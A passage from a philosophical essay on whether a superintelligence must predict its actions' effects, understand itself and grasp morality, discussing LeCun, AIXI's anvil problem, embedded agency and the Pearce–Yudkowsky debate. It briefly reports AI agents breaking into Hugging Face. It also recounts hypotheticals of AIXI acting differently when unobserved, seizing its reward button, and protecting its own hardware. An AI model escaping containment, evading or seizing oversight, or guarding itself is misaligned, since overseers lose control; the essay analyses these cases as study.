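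If LeCun is right, existing agents already do a great deal without predictive understanding, which makes it harder to argue that a superintelligence would need it. LeCun himself, however, thinks machines will eventually surpass humans but will need world models to do it.

Part of his case is about how language models are designed. In the slides, he says that agents built on them map states directly to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he says that a "pure" language model does no search. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he doesn't count these as pure language models.

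LeCun also argues that language is unusually easy to predict. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. As evidence, he points out that AI can pass the bar exam and win medals in mathematics, but no robot can clear a dinner table as well as a ten-year-old, and no car can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026, while granting that language models excel at programming and mathematics.

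The theorem covers agents whose policies map situations and goals to actions, which is the design LeCun says cannot predict. It shows that such an agent must contain a world model if it is competent at enough long goals, so a system's design alone does not show that it makes no predictions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, suggests how a language model could learn to predict the results of actions. The model's training text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened next, so getting better at predicting the text may also make the model better at predicting those results.

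But the theorem also supports LeCun's broader claim, because it implies that language models could never become general agents if they could not predict what their actions do. Richens and colleagues take their result as a reason to build explicit world models of the kind LeCun favours.

### What language-model agents can predict

Recent research suggests that language models can predict the results of at least some actions, especially in software. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a language model that reads a machine-learning program and, without running it, predicts what it will print, including whether it will crash and how well it will score. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict how proposed experiments will turn out, based on records of earlier ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate seven kinds of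 environment that agents work in. Agents that practised in deliberately altered versions of these simulations performed better than agents trained only in the real environments.

These systems make explicit predictions, which ordinary agents may not do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* also observes that research on language-model agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions rather than predicting their results. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that such agents struggle in many settings that require anticipating consequences. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that these agents have only fragments of a world model, scattered across their instructions, internal weights and tools, where they are hard to inspect or update.

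Some researchers are trying to fix this by training agents to predict what their actions will do. The agent in *WMLLM* (2026) has to predict the consequences of each solution it proposes before it acts, and its training penalises it for wrong predictions. There would be little point in this training unless language models do not yet foresee consequences reliably but can learn to.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun's explanation was that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the barriers meant to contain them were leaky (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He may be right about who was at fault, but his explanation fits poorly with the claim that agents can't predict the outcomes of their actions. Breaking into a company's computers takes a series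 of steps, most of which are useful only because of what they make possible later. A system with no information about what its commands would do could hardly have managed it.

LeCun's claim therefore seems too strong for software and more plausible for physical tasks in kitchens and on roads. The theorem gives us reason to expect this unevenness, since an agent must contain accurate predictions only where it is competent at goals that take many steps. A superintelligence would have to be competent nearly everywhere, so it could not have the gaps LeCun describes.

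Ziqin Yuan and Jaymari Chua similarly argue in *Situation Perception* (2026) that superintelligence requires the ability to simulate possible futures. They distinguish between what a system expects to observe and what it expects to happen if it intervenes. If a siren always sounds before the valley floods, hearing it is a good reason to expect a flood, but switching it off will not prevent one. Yuan and Chua think language models have mostly learned the first kind of expectation. This is a reasonable worry about systems that learn from text, but less so about agents that also learn by trying things and seeing what happens.

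### Why no intelligence could foresee everything

A superintelligence would need to predict the results of its actions, but it could not predict all of them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, uses chaos theory to argue for this limit. In a chaotic system, any uncertainty about the present grows exponentially over time. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year.

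Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that the uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk (5¹² is about 244 million). Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely would allow predictions for fewer than nine extra bounces. Quantum physics rules out even this improvement, because measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain.

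More intelligence does not remove this limit, but it may help with predicting long-run statistics. A good enough model might predict how often a reservoir will overflow in a century, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain in the valley on a particular day next spring. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even such statistics change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

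An online reply, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that if living in a chaotic world prevented a superintelligence from achieving its goals, it would also prevent humans from achieving theirs, which it doesn't. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Engineers already do this when they build a spillway large enough for any likely storm instead of trying to forecast each one. These replies show that a machine could be very powerful despite chaos, but not that it could foresee everything it causes, since a plan that works in any weather may still have side effects that depend on the weather.

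Any superintelligence would be a physical machine with limited memory and time, so it would also have to leave out details it can't predict or doesn't need. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says that one could in principle describe their conversation using quantum field theory, but that the measurements and calculations would be hopelessly large. Scientists simplify instead. For example, the ideal gas law gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity, without using the position of any molecule.

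How much detail a machine can leave out of its predictions depends partly on its goals. A planner whose only goal is to generate electricity might model the villagers as a group, much as the gas law describes a gas without tracking each molecule. It could not ignore them, because people who learn that a reservoir is about to cover their homes may go to court, block the road or damage the dam. A planner that can handle goals involving people has to predict in broad terms what people will do and what will happen to them. A superintelligent planner would therefore almost certainly know that flooding the valley would kill many of the three hundred people there, although it might not know which of them would reach the hill in time.

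## Can a superintelligence be blind to what its actions do to itself?

The planner in the valley could forecast the flood to the centimetre and still submerge its own computers, because its simulation treated it as an observer outside the valley. AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of perfect intelligence, has the same gap, though it sounds like a careless bug that no superintelligence would have. AIXI is an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, and it gets the highest possible score on the measure he later devised with Legg.

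### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. As in Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it has received so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs.

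Suppose AIXI controls a sluice gate, and there are only three programs to consider. In the 10-bit program, opening the gate earns a reward of 1 every day and leaving it shut earns nothing. In the 12-bit program, opening it earns 1 on odd-numbered days and leaving it shut earns 1 on even-numbered days. In the 13-bit program, only leaving it shut ever earns anything. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. On day one, opening the gate has an expected reward of 10/11, so AIXI opens it and receives 1. This rules out the 13-bit program and leaves the others with 80% and 20% of the weight. On day two, AIXI opens the gate again, expecting 0.8, and receives nothing. Only the 12-bit program now fits, and AIXI makes no more mistakes.

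The real AIXI considers infinitely many programs and plans ahead to a fixed horizon. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action at step $k$ when the horizon is step $m$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. The sum on the right adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given future. Each of the other sums averages over what AIXI might receive at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at that step.

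### An ideal that nobody can run

Researchers treat AIXI as an ideal because it assumes almost nothing about the world except that a computer could simulate it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists several results in its favour. No agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own behaviour perfectly in the long run.

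This last guarantee does not cover actions that AIXI never takes, so even this ideal agent can be permanently wrong about what some of its actions would do. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could choose a language in which one of the shortest programs describes a world that punishes any departure from a certain routine with zero reward forever. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI might then follow the routine forever, as long as it brought reasonably high reward, and never find out that the punishment wasn't real.

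Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can work out exactly which programs fit the evidence. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify them all. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a computer could not find AIXI's choices even by making a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Such guesses can work for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward, although nobody watching could be sure that the guesses had stopped changing.

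AIXI can never discover that it exists, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate an environment with AIXI in it. A cut-down version called AIXItl is computable but has a similar problem. It considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and it is much too big to be one of them.

### Dropping the anvil

Suppose engineers could somehow run AIXI on a computer in a steel box, with a camera and a robot arm that can reach an anvil. The Alignment Forum's entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens.

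In a made-up example, AIXI has 100 days left before its horizon and earns 0.5 a day from its ordinary work, or 50 in total. It has never seen anything heavy hit the box. Programs with 90% of the weight predict that crushing the box won't change its rewards, and the other 10% predict that it will raise them to 0.8 a day, or 80 in total. The expected total from dropping the anvil is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53, so AIXI drops it. The true total is zero, because the anvil breaks the machine that was choosing the actions.

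AIXI may predict exactly how the steel will buckle, but its formula has a faulty assumption built in. The "max" signs mean that AIXI will take the best available action at every future step, whatever has happened in the environment by then. This holds for someone playing a video game, whose brain is outside the game, but not for a computer that an anvil can crush.

AIXI can represent some events that resemble death. A program might predict that the camera will go dark, the arm will stop responding and the reward will be zero forever. A program can also stop producing output, which Meulemans and colleagues interpret as the end of the world. But no program can describe a world that continues after AIXI stops choosing actions, or one in which damage to its processor makes it choose badly.

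In practice, a substitute might be enough. In the example, AIXI would leave the anvil alone if it gave more than about 6% of the weight to programs in which crushing the box ends all reward. The dispute is over whether it would give them that much weight before it crushed the box.

### Could AIXI learn to avoid the anvil?

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue between a critic and a defender of AIXI, argues that AIXI would not learn from past injuries that an action could permanently end its experience. A program that produces everything AIXI has seen so far and then goes permanently blank needs an extra instruction for going blank, and nothing in AIXI's past supports adding one. Bensinger compares this to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast, but has little reason to conclude from those injuries that the universe will end if they try again.

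The defender in the dialogue suggests training. A human could watch AIXI and lower its reward whenever the arm moved towards the anvil. Bensinger replies that this would teach AIXI which things its trainers consider dangerous, and it might expect no punishment for a danger they had overlooked. It would also notice that the punishments came from a person with a hand on a button, and might try the anvil when the person was out of the room. (Bensinger expects that AIXI would eventually try to seize the button. An agent could therefore outwit its engineers and still not know that it was inside the box.)

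A commenter on the dialogue points out that human children also need constant supervision to stop them killing themselves by accident. Bensinger answers that children make these mistakes out of ignorance, which experience can cure, while AIXI makes them because of how it initially assigns weights. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that experience could never correct AIXI's behaviour, because strong enough evidence can overcome bad initial weights.

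The entry on the *Anvil Problem* mentions a possible repair that would supply such evidence by changing how AIXI interprets past actions it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers open the box and harmlessly interfere with the processor, so that the arm swings right when AIXI's rule selects left. Standard AIXI would treat the swing as its own past action and learn nothing about the box from it. The repaired version works out what it would have chosen, sees that the arm did something else, and looks for an explanation in the environment. After enough tests, the simplest explanation is that disturbing the box disturbs the arm. The repaired version can then infer that crushing the box would probably disturb the arm permanently.

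This seems to answer the objection about anvils, at least if engineers run the tests before they hand over the anvil. But the repaired AIXI would still believe that the box sits between its decisions and the arm and can spoil them, not that the box does its thinking. That belief is enough to make it avoid damage, but gives it no obvious way to predict how a faster processor would improve its decisions.

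### Agents inside their world

An agent inside the world it acts on faces other difficulties besides falling anvils. Demski and Garrabrant explain them by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. AIXI is like Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives in the world she is trying to change, as every real agent does.

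Unlike Alexei, Emmy has no clear boundary between what she does and what happens to her. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete and accurate description of it. AIXI learns by crossing wrong entries off a list of possible worlds, but Emmy's list can't contain even one fully correct entry. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can break, and she can rebuild herself. If she does, she needs a way to know that the new version will still pursue her goals.

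Giving Emmy more information about herself would not solve all of this, because an agent that knows what it will do can have trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10.

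Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count any "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

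Ordinary probability has a problem here too. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If Emmy is certain she won't take the $10, calculating the probability of any outcome given that she does means dividing zero by zero.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI has beliefs about its environment but none about where its own actions come from. The most direct way to change this is to let the same programs explain both. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each program it considers produces the whole history, in which the agent's actions alternate with what it receives from the environment. Its own actions are therefore evidence about what kind of world it is in.

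Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that in one sense it does. They considered an environment that copies the agent's last action. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the copying will continue, though a person would spot the pattern almost at once. Ordinary AIXI learns it easily. An agent that also has to explain its own actions can therefore be worse at predicting everything else.

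The failure may never occur in practice. It requires a sequence of actions that is chosen to defeat the predictor and that no computer could generate, and joint AIXI might never act that way. It is difficult to prove much about joint AIXI's actions because they are harder to compute than anything its programs can produce, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case.

But they also proved that joint AIXI can learn any environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever actions it takes, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to one. Without rescaling, they add up to less than one because some programs stop before producing that symbol. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

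Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and they try to remove the underlying difficulty. In their framework, a program describes a "universe", which contains both the agent and its surroundings. If the true universe is among those the agent considers, its predictions eventually become accurate. But the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its predictions, which depend on the list of universes it considers. Adding the true universe to the list changes the agent's predictions and therefore its behaviour. This changes the true universe, which may again be missing from the list.

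Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an imaginary device that any program can query to get the prediction the agent's own method would produce. The definition is circular, because the method must account for programs that query the device, but they prove that a consistent version exists. An agent with this device can consider universes that contain both itself and other agents that predict it.

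The framework also avoids dividing by zero, because the agent gives every action some probability and can therefore work out the consequences of each. Predicting its own actions also changes how the agent behaves. Suppose two identical copies must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends betrayal. An agent that predicts both choices together expects its copy to do the same as it does, so it cooperates.

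Whether such an agent would drop the anvil seems to depend on how it plans. One version in the paper calculates the best action for every future step, which keeps the assumption that causes the anvil problem. Another plans only a few steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. It could in principle predict that it will act badly, or not at all, once the anvil lands.

These agents are no easier to build than AIXI, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how such an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure. An agent that predicts its own actions could also get stuck in a new way, because it might treat any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never depart from them.

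### Does AIXI count as an example?

One argument that superintelligence does not require self-understanding is that AIXI meets a precise definition of maximal intelligence but cannot discover that it exists. This kind of ignorance would often be harmless. If the planner for the valley ran on computers on another continent, its actions on the river would be unlikely to damage them, and it could forecast the flood as well as a planner that knew where its computers were. Humans have also managed with mistaken ideas about themselves. Many people have believed that their minds were souls that did not depend on their brains, and most of them still avoided physical dangers such as cliffs.

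But AIXI gets its top score on a test that cannot detect this weakness, because none of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula can damage the agent or change how it chooses. AIXI also could not be built, so it is weak evidence about which abilities real machines could do without.

A real superintelligence would have to run on some kind of hardware, and Bostrom's definition requires it to outdo people in virtually all domains of interest. Looking after computers is presumably one of them. A system that protected every computer except its own would be worse at this than an ordinary technician. It would also be bad at improving itself, and Good expected self-improvement to cause an intelligence explosion. Bensinger argues that agents like AIXI would not undergo an intelligence explosion, even if training stopped them from destroying themselves.

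A superintelligence needs to predict how its actions will affect whatever its future actions depend on, including its hardware, its power supply and the people who can switch it off. It doesn't need a correct theory of its own mind, and may not even need a concept of itself. People who believed in souls were wrong about what minds are, but they could predict very well what a fall would do to their ability to walk, see and work. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue suggests that an agent with goals about the world, rather than about its own rewards, could find itself in its model of the world. A paperclip maximiser might then protect a certain computer for the same reason it protects its steel mills, because fewer paperclips would exist without it. To do this, it would have to predict that the commands running the mills come from that computer and would stop if something crushed it, a prediction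 that AIXI's formula has no way to express.

AIXI therefore shows that one can describe an agent that predicts and plans extremely well without understanding itself, but only if its environment cannot alter it. A superintelligence that is part of its environment would need to predict how its actions would affect it, although it could never do so completely, because a full model of itself would have to include that model. It might be able to predict that doubling its memory would make it better at engineering, but not what it would then invent.

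## Can a system simulate an outcome without understanding it?

Suppose the planner's forecast for the valley no longer has any gaps. Its simulation is correct in every physical detail and follows each atom of the river, the houses and the three hundred villagers through the first day of the flood. But the planner has no concept of a person, a pain or a promise, and its forecast is only a list of where every atom will be at every moment. (No real machine could produce such a list, because there are too many atoms and chaos would soon spoil the calculation.)

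If an engineer asks the planner how many people will die, the planner in a sense already has the answer, because the number depends on what the atoms do. But it can't give the answer, because it can't identify which atoms belong to a person or which changes count as dying. Promises are even harder to identify. Suppose the power company has promised the mayor to keep the gates shut until everyone has left. A promise can be a signature, a handshake or a nod, and no physical feature distinguishes those that are promises from those that aren't. The planner could have the position of every atom in the mayor's office that afternoon and still be unable to identify that opening the gates would break a promise.

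This matters even if the planner's only goal is to make a turbine turn. It could try to simulate every plan and choose the one that turns the turbine fastest, but there are too many plans. Suppose it needs a letter that will persuade the villagers to leave. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible letters of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Somebody who knows what a promise is would ignore nearly all of them, offer each family a new house and compare a few wordings. The planner would also learn very little from experience. If one family accepts an offer, a person would expect similar families to accept it too, but the planner can't tell which families are similar.

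The philosopher David Pearce (2012) argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that predicting people by solving the equations for their atoms would take longer than the age of the universe, and that people who hear a prediction about themselves can set out to make it false. Concepts help a great deal with the first difficulty but don't remove the second, which humans face too. A machine that could outwit people would have to group atoms into people, keep track of what they want, and expect them to resent a broken promise. It would then have concepts of a person and a promise, at least as categories it uses to predict, and a concept of pain as a state that people avoid, complain about and remember. It is harder to say whether there is more to know about pain than this.

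### The argument from performance

The example suggests a general argument that a superintelligence can't be missing any understanding it needs. If a gap in understanding makes a system worse at something, such as persuading people or predicting who will resist, then a superintelligence doesn't have that gap, because it is better than humans at those things. If the gap doesn't affect anything the system can do, then it is irrelevant to a definition based on performance.

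The first half of this dilemma is a strong objection to the planner that knows only atoms, which would be hopeless at dealing with people. It is a weaker objection to planners with smaller deficiencies, because a superintelligence has to be much better than humans, not perfect. Suppose a good human negotiator can tell in 70% of cases whether a family will accept an offer. A planner with a crude idea of what promises are might manage 90%, because it has studied millions of negotiations. A planner with a better idea might manage 95%, but the crude one still easily beats the human. A superintelligence could therefore have gaps in its understanding that reduce its performance, as long as it made up for them in other ways.

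The second half is true, but it is a point about definitions. A perfect counterfeit banknote is still counterfeit, even if it buys as much as a real one and no test of the paper would tell them apart. Similarly, a system could lack some kind of understanding without any test of its abilities revealing the lack. The argument shows that superintelligence, defined by performance, doesn't require that kind of understanding, but it doesn't show that no such understanding exists.

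### Grasping why

Moral understanding is a good test of the dilemma, because some of it clearly shows in what a person can do. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat, asks a friend and takes the friend's word for it. If the friend is right and trustworthy, this person may now know that eating meat is wrong, but they still don't understand why.

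Hills explains understanding why as a set of abilities. Suppose the moral claim is that flooding the village is wrong, and the reason is that it would drown people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who understands why flooding it is wrong judges that the claim is true and that this is the reason for it. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer the claim from the reason and the reason from the claim, including in similar cases they haven't met before. For example, if they learn that closing a bridge would stop ambulances from reaching patients, they can conclude that closing it would probably be wrong. If they learn only that closing it would be wrong, they can work out that the ambulances are the reason.

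A correct simulation does not supply all of this, even for a planner that has the concept of a person. It can show that the villagers will drown, but it will also show that the trout will move downstream, the church roof will collapse and the turbine will produce 100 units of power. Nothing in the simulation marks one of these facts as the reason the flood is wrong. The planner can find causes by rerunning the simulation with changes. If the valley stays dry when the gate doesn't jam, the jammed gate caused the flood. But if the planner removes the villagers and runs the flood again, it will learn only that nobody drowns. It can conclude that this flood would be less wrong only if it already thinks it matters whether people drown.

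Hills holds that people usually can't pass on moral understanding just by telling someone a moral truth, because it involves abilities that take practice. So if engineers gave the planner the rule that it must never flood a village, it might still divert the river and leave the village without water. The rule doesn't cover that case, but anyone who grasped the reason for the rule would see the problem. In a similar human example, which Hills takes from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism and racism but can recognise only the blatant cases, so he needs other people to point out the rest.

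A superintelligence would probably be much better at this than Peter. An examiner who tested it on all of Hills's abilities might never catch it out, even if it was only predicting what wise people would say and didn't itself judge that the flood was wrong. Most of what Hills describes therefore falls under the first half of the dilemma, since lacking it would make a system worse at moral advice. The judgement itself may fall under the second half, because its absence might never show. (Hills also holds that nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so her account applies only if there are moral truths.)

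Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has lost a home in a flood may see why it is so bad to destroy one, even if they could have recited the same reasons before the flood. The objection belongs to an older dispute, which *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* outlines. Sentimentalists think people need feelings to learn moral truths about particular situations, while rationalists think reason alone can supply moral knowledge. If the sentimentalists are right, a planner that has never felt anything can't know that the flood is wrong, however good its simulation is.

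### Full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce goes further and argues that a mind without access to experience misses some of the most important facts about the world. He calls his ideal a "full-spectrum superintelligence" and gives six provisional requirements for it. It must combine what it senses into a single picture of the world, and it must have a self. It must be able to take other minds' points of view, tell the important from the trivial, and reason within many different states of consciousness, including dreams and a bat's experience of echolocation. The sixth requirement is the mathematical and verbal ability that IQ tests measure, which is the only one Pearce thinks faster computers will clearly improve.

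He argues that a mind must be able to access what others feel to be fully superintelligent, because otherwise it is ignorant of something real. He also argues that any mind with this access would be moved by what it found. If both claims are right, no full-spectrum superintelligence would drown the villagers to generate extra electricity.

The first part resembles an argument that the philosopher Frank Jackson made in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If so, there was something to know beyond all the physical facts. Likewise, a planner with a perfect simulation and no feelings would not know what drowning is like.

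Philosophers have resisted this conclusion, and Jackson himself later gave it up. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but doesn't learn a new fact. Others think she comes to know a fact she already knew in a new way, like someone who knows that the morning star is bright and then learns that the evening star, which is the same planet, is bright. On either view, the planner's simulation could include every fact about drowning.

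Even if Mary does learn a new fact, it is hard to say what it helps her predict. In the room, she already knew everything physical about how people respond to red, including what they say about it. Pearce accepts that physics completely describes how matter behaves, so his claim that a machine without experience would be bad at predicting people must be about what is practical. The claim has some force, because humans often predict how frightened people will act by imagining being frightened, which is much easier than calculating what their neurons will do. But a machine might have other shortcuts, such as records of how millions of frightened people have behaved.

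A machine without experience would be most likely to fall short in the study of experience itself. Pearce imagines a tribe whose members are all blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that causes visual experiences and tries to tell the others how important these are, and they conclude that he is mad. A machine without feelings might dismiss reports of pain in the same way, or it might predict the reports perfectly and see nothing further to explain. This could be an intellectual weakness, but Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so one weak subject might not disqualify the machine. A reply in the comments on Pearce's essay *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* grants that an AI without experience could take over the world, and claims only that it could not explore the full range of conscious states.

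### Pearce and Yudkowsky

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013 in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ*, a post published that year on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The post used a woman named Jane, who chooses a hamburger, as a model of rationality. Pearce objected that Jane had ignored the cow, whose preference to stay alive was much stronger than her preference for a burger. The discussion then turned to whether a paperclip maximiser could understand suffering and still not care.

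Yudkowsky said that a paperclip maximiser would feel no pleasure or pain, and that it could predict creatures that do without coming to feel either itself. Pearce replied that if the machine ever discovered what agony was like, it would have learned something fundamental about the world, and he couldn't see how it would keep the same goals afterwards. Another commenter applied Pearce's argument in reverse, suggesting that people who don't want to maximise paperclips have failed to understand how appealing paperclips are.

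Yudkowsky's best reply was that to know something is to narrow down the ways the world might be. In that sense, the machine could know exactly how Pearce's brain represents happiness, how much Pearce wants it and why he writes papers about how hard it is to describe. Nothing Pearce did afterwards would surprise it. One could still say that the machine doesn't know happiness because it has never been happy. But if knowing a feeling means being moved by it, humans can't know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser either, unless they start wanting to make paperclips above all else.

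He also tried to explain why the machine seems to be missing something. When people imagine knowing what happiness is, they remember being happy. They then picture the machine without that feeling, so it seems to them to lack some knowledge.

The reply shows that a machine could predict happy people perfectly without being happy. It is a weaker argument that there is nothing else to know, because it assumes that knowing something means ruling out possibilities, and Mary seems to learn something even though she has none left to rule out. Yudkowsky would say that what she gains isn't knowledge in the sense that matters for intelligence. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it is close to the second half of the dilemma.

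Pearce's best reply was that pain and paperclips are not alike. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken? (2014)*, a collection of his comments, he claims that "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself", so a feeling that left someone indifferent would not be agony. Nobody has shown that anything could feel that paperclips matter in a way unrelated to pleasure or pain, so the conscious paperclip maximiser in the comparison may not be a possible mind. This is a good answer to the claim that any motive could come with a matching feeling, but it doesn't apply to the original paperclip maximiser, which feels nothing.

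Yudkowsky also argued that Pearce could not rule out that machine without denying that a superintelligence could answer certain factual questions, such as which plan would lead to the most paperclips. If a system can find the answer, someone can connect the system to equipment that carries out the plan. Pearce never showed why a superintelligence couldn't answer the question, and in the same collection he accepted that "narrow" superintelligences might turn humans into paperclips with no insight into what this meant for the humans. By that point, Pearce and Yudkowsky disagreed less about which machines could exist than about which of them deserved to be called superintelligent.

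### Would sharing their pain stop the flood?

The second part of Pearce's argument is that a mind with real access to others' suffering would not cause it. A sociopath seems to be a counterexample, since he knows that his victims suffer and doesn't care, but Pearce answers that the sociopath represents their suffering poorly. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. Pearce thinks a full-spectrum superintelligence would have a far more powerful version of this that covered every thought and feeling, and could no more hurt someone wantonly than hurt itself. He argues similarly that sadists who enjoy watching someone panic have an inaccurate idea of what panic is, because the person panicking doesn't enjoy it.

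This argument works better against sadism than against indifference. The planner in the valley drowns people because it wants the electricity, not because it enjoys drowning them. Early surgeons could feel for their patients and still operate on them without anaesthetic. Similarly, the planner might share the villagers' terror and still open the gates if it wanted the electricity badly enough.

Sharing the villagers' terror might also give the system the wrong motive. If it felt a perfect copy of a villager's fear, it would want the fear to stop, and the easiest way to do that would be to end the simulation. Humans sometimes cross the road to avoid a beggar whose misery upsets them. Pearce would reply that a fully rational mind gives its own point of view no special weight. Jane considers tomorrow's headache although she can't feel it today, and Pearce thinks that caring about her own future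 pain while ignoring the cow's pain is an illusion of perspective. But this is a separate argument about rationality, and it needs more than access to experience, because a planner could accept that its own point of view isn't special and still want only electricity.

Pearce's argument also depends on how the machine is built. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the benevolence essay, points out that humans seem to understand others by reusing the parts of the mind that they use to understand themselves. If a superintelligence does it differently, Worley sees no reason to expect empathy. A commenter on LessWrong went further and suggested that a designer could keep a model of a suffering person in a separate compartment, where it would inform the machine's predictions without affecting its goals. Pearce can reply that such a machine doesn't fully understand suffering, but then his claim that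 full understanding brings concern would be true only by definition.

Pearce's conclusion would not be very reassuring for humans even if it were true, because he accepts that a full-spectrum superintelligence might take people apart and turn their matter into something that feels more bliss than a human can.

### Normative competence without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine doesn't need feelings to care about moral rules. If they are right, a superintelligence without feelings could follow such rules without needing some other reason to. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a person counts as a full member of society by having two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life go well. They argue that a system with no feelings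 could have both.

The sense of justice is more relevant to the planner. Rawls divided it into understanding principles of justice, applying them, and acting from them. Understanding the principles means knowing what they are and the general beliefs that justify them. Applying them means working out, for example, whether a policy would violate some group's basic liberties. Neither seems to require any feeling. Acting from the principles is more difficult because it means more than doing what they require. A citizen who obeys fair rules only while it benefits him lacks a sense of justice.

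Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this citizen's flaw is unreliability, not a lack of warm feeling. Rawls needed people who would keep to fair terms even when they would gain by breaking them. Feelings may help produce this commitment in humans, but training or built-in monitoring might produce it in a machine. Researchers could test for it by placing the machine in a series of simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it applied the same principles each time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call the result a general kind of "normative competence", the ability to use moral norms to form judgements and limit actions.

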